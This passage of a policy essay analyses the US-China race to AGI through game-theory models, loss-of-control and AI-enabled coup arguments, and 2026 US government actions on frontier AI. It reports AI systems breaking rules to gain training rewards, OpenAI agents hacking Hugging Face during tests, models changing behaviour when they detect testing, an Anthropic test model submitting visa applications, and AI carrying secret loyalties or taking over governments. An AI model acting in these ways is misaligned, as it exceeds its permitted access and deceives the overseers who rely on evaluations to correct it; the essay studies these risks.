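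Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both countries to prefer restraint. That isn't always enough, because a large enough prize can be worth a small risk. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how large the risk must be. Suppose a safe win has value W, losing control has value −D, and a winner loses control with probability p. Racing alone then has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, while mutual restraint, in which nobody builds superintelligence, has a value of zero. Racing alone is worse when p is greater than W / (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

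The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but people who fear losing control of AGI think that building it amounts to using it. A country that had held back would then have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. That figure would be about right if losing control were only as bad as winning is good, but most people would think that human extinction is much worse than that.

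In the post's model, how bad it is to lose the race affects how much a government must trust its rival before it holds back, but not the 10% threshold. The table applies the same model, assuming that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good and that both countries are equally likely to win if both race.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Trust needed if losing the race is as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if losing the race is three times as bad |
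|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

A government that expects the winner to remove it from power has much more to fear from losing the race than one that expects a hard bargain over trade. If racing carries a 20% risk of losing control of the AGI, the first government might need to be 62% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, while the second might need to be only 44% sure.

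Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses only between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Racing is always better if the expected gain from moving faster exceeds the shared cost of the added danger:

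(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here A is the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, c the shared harm, and x the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats one that accelerates. If x is 30% and coming first is worth 10 units more than coming second, a country gains 2 units by accelerating, so it will race if the harm from the danger is less than 2 units.

In this model, a worse fate for the loser can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because it widens the gap between A and B. The loser's fate matters more here because somebody always builds AGI, and a country that holds back can still end up second. So an agreement to go slowly is more fragile than an agreement to stop. Abraham and colleagues assume that even the country in second place gets some benefit from AGI, which would hardly apply to a government that the winner had removed. They also assume that both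 countries hold the same beliefs about the risks and rewards, but in reality the two may disagree badly.

Cooperation becomes easier in a version of the RAND model where the countries choose again each round and AGI may take many rounds to arrive. Each country can then punish the other for speeding up, and if ordinary AI is profitable at the normal pace, both have something to lose by rushing. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create the conditions for cooperation.

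### An AI that nobody controls

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks losing control of AGI is so likely that no country could win the race to build it. In *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against Amodei's entente strategy, he calls the contest a "suicide race" because both countries lose if either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

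His reason is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, which does not stop them from wanting bad things, and he compares it to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling an AGI. He does not believe companies that claim to have a secret plan, because a company with a plan would have reason to publish it. Even if it lost the race, it would rather have its competitor's AGI under control than have machines take over.

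Tegmark expects the entente strategy to end in the "overthrow of the US government and all current human power centers" by machines. If he is right, the American and Chinese governments would both fall, but neither would have overthrown the other.

A government that was certain it could gain nothing by racing could hold back without trusting its rival. Tegmark therefore thinks that the United States and China could each forbid uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, much as they keep unsafe drugs and aircraft off the market. They would push ahead quickly with "tool AI", which is controllable AI that helps with particular goals, and would then press the rest of the world to adopt similar rules.

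But self-interest would stop a government from racing only if loss of control were close to certain. If a government put the risk at 20%, it might still race against a rival it did not trust. Tegmark bases his pessimism on his knowledge of the field, and other experts disagree. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, so a majority did not. Tegmark's alternative also depends on a clear line between a tool and an AGI. A company could cross that line gradually as it gave a useful tool more memory, more software and more freedom to act.

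The evidence from 2026 supports a weaker claim, that developers do not reliably control even the AI they have now. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of the rewards used to train them. They cite investigations by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. They also report that frontier models can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. This falls far short of an AI taking over a country, and investigators could still reconstruct what the agents had done. But a developer that did not prevent such a break-in has little basis for promising a government that it could control a superintelligence.

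### Who the winner would be

People who say that "America" or "China" would win rarely ask who would control the AI. It might be the government as a whole, one leader or a company's chief executive. If nobody had control, the AI would act on its own goals. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

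AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants on whom even a dictator depends today. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- An institution's leaders could have a workforce of AI systems that was loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into an AI, which other people would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

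A secret loyalty, where an AI covertly obeys the person who built it, would be a particular problem for a government that expected to dominate its rival. The government could take over a company's AI, connect it to its armed forces and use it to threaten a foreign country, without realising that it had given the AI's builder control of its own defences.

A coup in the United States would not necessarily save China's government. A president who used AI to escape control by Congress and the courts could still attack China, and fewer people would be able to stop him. The danger to American democracy is therefore a reason for Americans not to want the race, but it does not make China's defeat less likely.

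Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap because it treats the United States as a single actor that wants to preserve its democracy. A president or company head who expected to control the AI might not count the loss of democracy as a cost, and might therefore prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. That person could face a prisoner's dilemma even if the country as a whole faced a trust dilemma.

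Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to them with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent providers. These safeguards are hard to combine with a secret national project that puts the best AI in one place.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Supporters of an American lead respond to the danger of losing control of AI by arguing, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country can stop without falling behind its rival only if it is ahead.

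*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game theory preprint, partly supports this. In its model, each of two countries either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. A country that pauses slows down but stays in the contest. In the model, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and a country with a long lead may choose to pause while the country behind keeps racing.

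Suppose that the winner takes everything, and that the leader would have an 88% chance of coming first if both countries made the same choice. With the low level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use for one of their cases, their formulas give the following results:

| | Leader races | Leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leader comes first, if the rival races | 88% | 62% |
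| Chance of catastrophe | 15% | about 6% |

The leader's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half, so a lead does provide some safety. But it also gives the rival a 38% chance of winning. The leader would accept this if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The country behind would keep racing unless it thought a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad. The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. They also assume that a pause makes the leader's own AI completely safe.

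The weak point of the argument for a lead is that nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligence. A six-month lead would help only if six months were enough. If learning this took ten years, a two-year lead would run out long before the work was done, and the leader would have to choose between building an unsafe AI and falling behind.

The leader also has to be willing to use its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner took for granted that the United States would make safety an important goal, and they see little sign of this in a Trump administration that seeks "global AI dominance". They point out that he also seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. He would need to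 establish these assumptions to show that a US lead would achieve what he wants.

The other argument for racing is that neither state can trust its rival to hold back. This is a sound reason not to stop alone, and Katzke and Futerman agree, since holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome in their game too. But when the argument is used against any agreement, it often assumes what it needs to prove. Aschenbrenner's fear that one party to a treaty would cheat makes sense only if that party can expect to keep control of its AI, since otherwise it would gain nothing by cheating.

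A government might still break an agreement because it wrongly believed that its own scientists had solved the problem. Rendall and colleagues warn that when several parties can act, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. This is the best reason to doubt that a trust dilemma would end in restraint. Restraint requires each government to believe in the danger, to believe that the other does too, and to have some way of checking that the other is keeping its word.

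*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes a policy that does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. If this worked, the United States would fear losing the race less, so it could hold back without needing to trust its rival as much.

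## The view that AGI would not decide the contest

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would be decisive and treat this as a reason not to race. Other writers doubt that it would be decisive. They expect AI to change both countries a great deal, and most want the United States to stay ahead. But they think a country with AGI would still have to build factories, train soldiers and keep its allies while its rival was catching up. On this view, the overthrow fails at the second or third step, because the lead runs out before the leading country is strong enough to defeat a nuclear power.

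### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this case at length. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change the rivalry. He argues that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to use the AGI for particular valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to be cost-effective compared with other ways of doing them. For example, an AGI might plan a navy's supply runs very well but add little to its strength if officers already plan them competently and the main shortage is of ships.

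Advocates of an American lead often leave out this stage. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances get so little attention. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) likewise criticizes American policy for resting on a fear that China would use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages".

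CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Stokes thinks all five would work in complicated ways and each has limits.

AGI could do office work and research for little more than the price of chips and electricity, but the supply of power stations, machines and raw materials would still limit economic growth, and China is strong in these. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, points out that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Even if an American AGI designed better products than Chinese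 engineers do, China might still manufacture more products.

A country whose AI supplied most of the world's news and advice could influence what people everywhere believed, but other governments can keep foreign systems out. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles and that China turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship. He concludes that exporting a technology does not by itself export its inventors' values. Blocking foreign systems protects the Party better than it protects the American government, since Americans can freely download Chinese models.

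Military capability takes time to develop, since an armed force has to build whatever weapons an AGI designs and learn to use them, as the Gulf War coalition did with its own. CNAS also sets a fairly low bar for AGI, defining it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Such an AI would give a general staff the equivalent of many more competent officers, but not necessarily a weapon that nobody else could think of. Aschenbrenner is writing about superintelligence, so he and Stokes disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

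The first country to build AGI could end up with less power than before. It would be the first to risk losing control of AGI, and it may face mass unemployment and public anger before its rival does. Stokes wants the United States to cushion AGI's effects on society to keep the country from breaking down. Other states may also distance themselves from a country that suddenly seems too powerful.

### While only one country has AGI

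CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, and both have it. The leader's best chance to overthrow its rival would come in the third phase.

The outcome depends on whether this period lasts longer than the leader needs to turn AGI into usable force. Suppose that the United States takes three years to design, build and deploy weapons that could disarm China, and that China builds its own AGI after one year. By the time the American weapons are ready, China has had two years to improve its defences with AGI. The United States is still a year ahead, but China is not helpless. If the weapons take only six months, the United States has six months to use them while China has no comparable answer. Of the methods that Aschenbrenner suggests, hacking and small drones are the most likely to be ready that soon.

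The phases may also blur into each other, because the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor visible from outside. American officials could spend months of their lead arguing about whether a company's newest model counted as AGI. Stokes advises the United States to track the performance of frontier systems and prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if a country can come second and recover. Frelinger and Mueller also hope that recovery is possible, and they modelled their plan for withstanding a rival's AGI on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

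Drexel thinks neither country is likely to have the most advanced AI to itself for long, because Chinese laboratories usually trail American ones by months. He writes that many of the people who built the atomic bomb wrongly expected the American advantage to last, and that clever diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to defeat the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, for instance, drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries.

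### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Coming first may matter less than it seems, according to a theory by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, than from dominating innovation in new industries, which is the common explanation for their rise. General-purpose technologies keep improving and find uses in almost every industry. Their gains often take decades to arrive and go mainly to the country that spreads the technology most widely. That depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each workplace.

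One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany looked like the stronger challenger in the new science-based industries. Its universities trained the best chemists, and by 1914 its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Britain had pioneered precision machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, and the British engineer Joseph Whitworth had proposed a standard screw thread in 1841.

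But American companies made the widest use of machine tools. Gunmakers had learned to cut metal parts so exactly that any part would fit any gun. Makers of sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars adopted the method, and mechanics carried their skills from one industry to the next. Ding largely credits the country's technical schools and land-grant colleges, which trained many mechanical engineers, and the professional societies that standardised parts and practices. Britain still trained most of its engineers through apprenticeships, and Germany's technical education emphasised laboratory work over workshop practice.

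By the First World War the United States was more productive than Britain, though it had not led in every new industry. The change took several decades, and Britain kept its government, navy and empire throughout.

A country can gain more from using a technology widely than from having the best version. AI raises national output by roughly the share of the economy where firms use it, multiplied by the increase in output there. Suppose American AI doubles output wherever firms use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy. American output rises by about 10%. If Chinese AI raises output by only 50%, but firms use it in 40% of the economy, Chinese output rises by about 20%.

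The Cipher Brief applies the same idea to the present rivalry. It describes AI as a continuous technology with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and says China is probably spreading AI faster. Its evidence includes more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ding, however, has argued that the United States is better placed, partly because many more of its universities employ researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Neither measure is very good, because people can download a free model and never use it, and a country can have excellent universities but companies that are slow to adopt AI. So even if spreading AI decides the contest, it is unclear who is ahead.

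### Eight possible worlds

Writers often disagree about the value of a lead because they imagine different futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sorts these futures by three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning progress stalls for a time and systems excel at some tasks but struggle with others? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or waiting to imitate what others build? The two possible answers to each question give eight worlds. The last column follows the essay for worlds one to five and extends its reasoning to the other three.

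| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What an American lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possibly lasting economic and military superiority |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the top, until China starts to race |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | A short advantage before others copy it |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A fleeting period alone at the top |
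| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | An edge in a long contest with lower stakes |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A steady edge with limited effects |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little, since both countries soon have the same AI |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Little, since the contest is over who spreads AI |

Aschenbrenner describes world one, while The Cipher Brief's account is closest to worlds seven and eight. A lead could be decisive in the first two worlds, or in worlds three and four if the leader acted before others had copied its AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance, and that catching up would then be equally likely to be hard or easy, should give the first two worlds a combined 25% chance.

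But the answers are not independent. If superintelligence comes from AI that improves itself, catching up is probably harder, because the leader's AI keeps improving. China's choice about whether to race could also change. According to the essay, China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first, so world two might soon turn into world one. In worlds one and four, the most aggressive American choice the essay raises is to stop others from reaching the same capability, which would contain China but could leave its government in place.

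### Limited wars

Scholars of international relations have another reason to doubt that the better-armed country gets its way. Most wars are limited because each government commits only as much as its aims are worth to it. The United States fought for twenty years in Afghanistan, a country with an economy less than a thousandth the size of the American one. It spent about $2.3 trillion, and the Taliban returned to power when it left in 2021. It could have sent far more soldiers and accepted far more deaths, but the aim was not worth that to Americans. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong countries lose small wars because only the weaker side is fighting for its survival.

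China's leaders would care more about staying in power than an American president would about removing them. If trying to remove them put American cities at risk, the president might well decide that a favourable settlement was enough.

Afghanistan is an awkward example, though, because the United States and its Afghan allies did overthrow the Taliban, in about two months in 2001. The United States lost the will to fight later, during the long effort to keep them out of power. Cheap AI-controlled weapons could also make a war less expensive, so that a government needed less public support to fight one. And if a war to remove the Chinese government became all-out, better technology would matter much more than it did in Afghanistan. The argument from limited war is a good reason to doubt that the leading state would try to overthrow its rival's government, but a weaker reason to think that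 it could not.

### A technology that does its own research

People who expect a decisive lead reply that the technologies in all these precedents, such as machine tools, could not improve themselves. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within about a decade and thinks it would immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought and war. If that is right, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to the effects of AGI.

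The reply is a serious problem for Ding's theory, which depends on a shortage of engineers who can fit a new technology to each workplace. AGI could do that work itself. A factory owner could adopt AI largely without waiting for colleges to train people, so changes that once took decades might take a few years. The owner would still need new machines, permits and customers.

AGI could also make population matter less to national power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI reshapes the sources of national power and that scholars are wrong to treat it as a separate capability. Power transition theory measures a country's power by its population, its productivity and its government's ability to draw on both. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the average American has to produce about four times as much as the average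 Chinese person for the two economies to be equal. But if an AGI can do almost any job, the size of the workforce depends partly on the number of chips, and the United States could make up for its smaller population with data centres.

The calculation about spreading AI also changes when one country's AI is much better. If American AI multiplied output by five in the tenth of the economy that used it, national output would rise by 40%, twice the Chinese gain in the earlier example. Ding's argument is stronger when the two countries' systems are of similar quality.

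Sceptics also have a poor recent record in predicting what AI can do. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that superintelligence is far off. Drexel relies partly on such a claim, that even many bullish researchers increasingly doubt that AI will improve itself faster than people can improve it. But the forecasters were wrong about a mathematics exam, and Stokes could accept any forecast of AI's abilities and still doubt how quickly a state could turn them into power.

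Another problem for the believers' reply is control. Katzke and Futerman, like Bauschard, argue that an AI strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances might not obey the United States.

### Evidence that would favour each view

Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. Some of that development will be visible before either country has AGI.

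| | A decisive lead becomes more likely if | A decisive lead becomes less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI systems do most of it, and each advance comes sooner than the last | Each advance needs many more chips and people |
| Catching up | The leader's advantage grows even though the follower has enough chips | The follower keeps matching new models within months |
| Economy | The country with the best AI grows much faster than one with slightly worse AI | Growth depends mainly on how widely firms use AI |
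| Weapons | Armed forces deploy weapons designed by AI within months | Testing and production still take years |

The speed of research is the most useful early sign of an intelligence explosion because the effects would appear there first, though AI companies may keep the evidence to themselves. Economic growth figures are public and hard to fake, but they would probably arrive too late to guide a decision about racing. The size of the current gap between the US and China is easy to misread because a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI was doing the research.

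## Whether the United States runs a national AGI programme

In the first of the five steps to an overthrow, a state controls the first AGI. People who expect this often picture a programme like the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb. The United States had no such programme for AGI as of December 2026. Private companies owned and funded the best American models and decided what to build next. But the government intervened much more forcefully in 2026 than before, and the law may let it go a good deal further.

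### Comparison with the Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The government owned the factories that made uranium and plutonium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

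Private companies did much of the work of the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. So a national AGI programme would not have to employ every researcher directly. But DuPont did not own the plutonium and could not sell it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and sell access to millions of customers.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and in its most expensive year it took roughly 0.4% of American economic output. The same share today would be about $120 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025. Much of that went on data centres for AI, and some went on warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, which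 covers drones as well as software.

| | Manhattan Project | American frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The federal government | Several competing companies |
| In charge | An army general | Company executives |
| Goal | One weapon | Products to sell now, and AGI later |
| Secrecy | Most workers did not know the purpose | Companies sell their models openly and keep their methods secret |
| Government money in a year | About 0.4% of output at the peak | About 0.04% of output (the Pentagon's 2026 request) |
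| Private money in a year | Very little | About 1.3% of output (four companies in 2025) |

Americans are spending a larger share of their economy on AI than they did on the atomic bomb, but the government is paying very little of it. That makes a state programme less necessary, since companies are already racing, but also harder to start. A government that took over frontier AI development would have to pay for it or let the companies keep selling to the public, which is difficult to combine with wartime secrecy.

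### What became of the call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission also wanted long-term contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies.

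In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal to the incoming president in its memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It observed that the United States "has no explicitly named national AGI program" and urged the country to start several at once. One would be a large AGI computing cluster on a military base, with a general in charge.

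Congress did not create a national AGI programme, but in the defence act of December 2025 it told the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study how AI might develop, up to and including AGI, and how the armed forces should respond. The committee is the closest thing the Pentagon has to a body charged with AGI, but it has no laboratory and does not build models.

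The Energy Department's Genesis Mission sounds much more like a Manhattan Project, and Trump compared the two when he ordered it in November 2025. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI that speeds up research in fields like fusion, materials and biotechnology. The programme is for using AI in science, and the department relies on private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for much of the technology. Genesis could still make a later AGI programme easier to set up. The national laboratories already design nuclear weapons, so they have secure computers and staff with security clearances, which an AI company would take a long time to match.

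The Pentagon also buys from the companies directly. In the summer of 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum total, $800 million, is about 0.2% of what the four big technology companies invested that year. Contracts of this size let the Pentagon use and adapt models that the companies were building anyway, but give it little say over what they build next.

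In his orders, Trump assumes that this division of labour will continue. His executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on protecting computer systems and developing advanced AI (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026).

### The eighteen-day ban on two Claude models

Ten days after that order, the government dealt far less collaboratively with Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an instruction to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic had announced both models only days earlier. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality and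 switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Officials feared there was a way round the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and called the order a misunderstanding. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

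Officials took a leading company's strongest models off the market within hours, without a new law, a court hearing or a public explanation. This is the best evidence that Washington could control an American AGI if it wanted to. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls the government's current treatment of frontier models a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

However, stopping people from using a model is much easier than using it for the state's own purposes. Commerce did not take the models or tell Anthropic what to train next. The order might have slowed American AI if it had lasted, because it shut some of Anthropic's staff out of their most capable tools. Groves, by contrast, gave foreign scientists central roles at Los Alamos.

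The companies still own American AI, but the Justice Department has since taken on the narrower job of protecting it. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that in November the department set up a task force to prevent misuse of the technology by foreign actors and fraudsters.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law that the president uses in *AI 2027* to gather chips for one company. He also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a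 label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic's AI as indispensable and the second as dangerous. After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand while the case over it continued.

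The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic could hardly have happened in a real national programme, because the government would have owned the models and set the rules for their use. Anthropic also stayed in business and released more capable models within months. But the Pentagon did not need Anthropic's consent as much as the dispute suggests. OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and said that its own contract kept similar limits. When several companies are close to the frontier, a government that fails to persuade one can go to another. It would be in a much weaker position if only one company had AGI and refused.

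### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a pledge on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The pledge is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times 2026, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

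CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the two parties set on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the same date. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX attended the meeting. Under these terms, the companies choose and pay the auditors, and their own directors judge the results.

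Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Despite its name, it is a task force that coordinates policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is a vice chair, and Hegseth is a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. So the security establishment has a large part in American AI policy, much as the scenario of rival state programmes supposes. But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says that the Force will not work as a research laboratory and that its main task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role.

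The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At a meeting, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting or "a failure to take responsibility". No new laws or rules were discussed there, so it is unclear what the leaders could do to a company that ignored them. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried.

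The most important part of the Force's work may be the system Michael is to build for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other failures. The charter also raises the possibility of making these notices compulsory. The government currently depends heavily on companies to tell it what they have built, and it cannot take control of an AGI it has not heard about.

### What officials mean by winning

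American officials constantly talk about winning, but mostly in terms of markets, technical standards and military strength. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the fullest official statement, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the administration calls victory a national security and economic imperative. In his opening statement, which Chiang reprints on a personal website, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology.

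The policies that came with the plan were far more ordinary than this language. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One speeds up data centre construction, another promotes exports of complete American AI systems, and the third requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be accurate and ideologically neutral. None of these would make much sense as part of a secret race to build a single weapon.

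Chip policy also suggests that Trump does not expect the first country to build superintelligence to rule the other. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A president who expected that outcome would be very unlikely to sell his rival the means of building superintelligence. Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's uranium so that other countries could not have it. Someone who thinks of winning as market share can defend the chip sales, because they keep Chinese companies using American products. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, described victory largely in those terms.

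Other officials give more weight to security. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with dangers from its adversaries. In a 2026 memo, Hegseth called for an "AI-first warfighting force". Both men want AI to make the United States stronger than its rivals, but neither statement mentions a plan to remove the rivals' governments.

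The Action Plan, the executive orders, the Accord and the announcement of the Force also do not give the overthrow of the Chinese government as an aim. Even the proposals for a Manhattan Project do not call for it. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival has turned into weapons against the United States, which would be an attack on machines. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to plan how it would use a decisive advantage without violence and let adversaries keep their sovereignty, but warns that this may be impossible.

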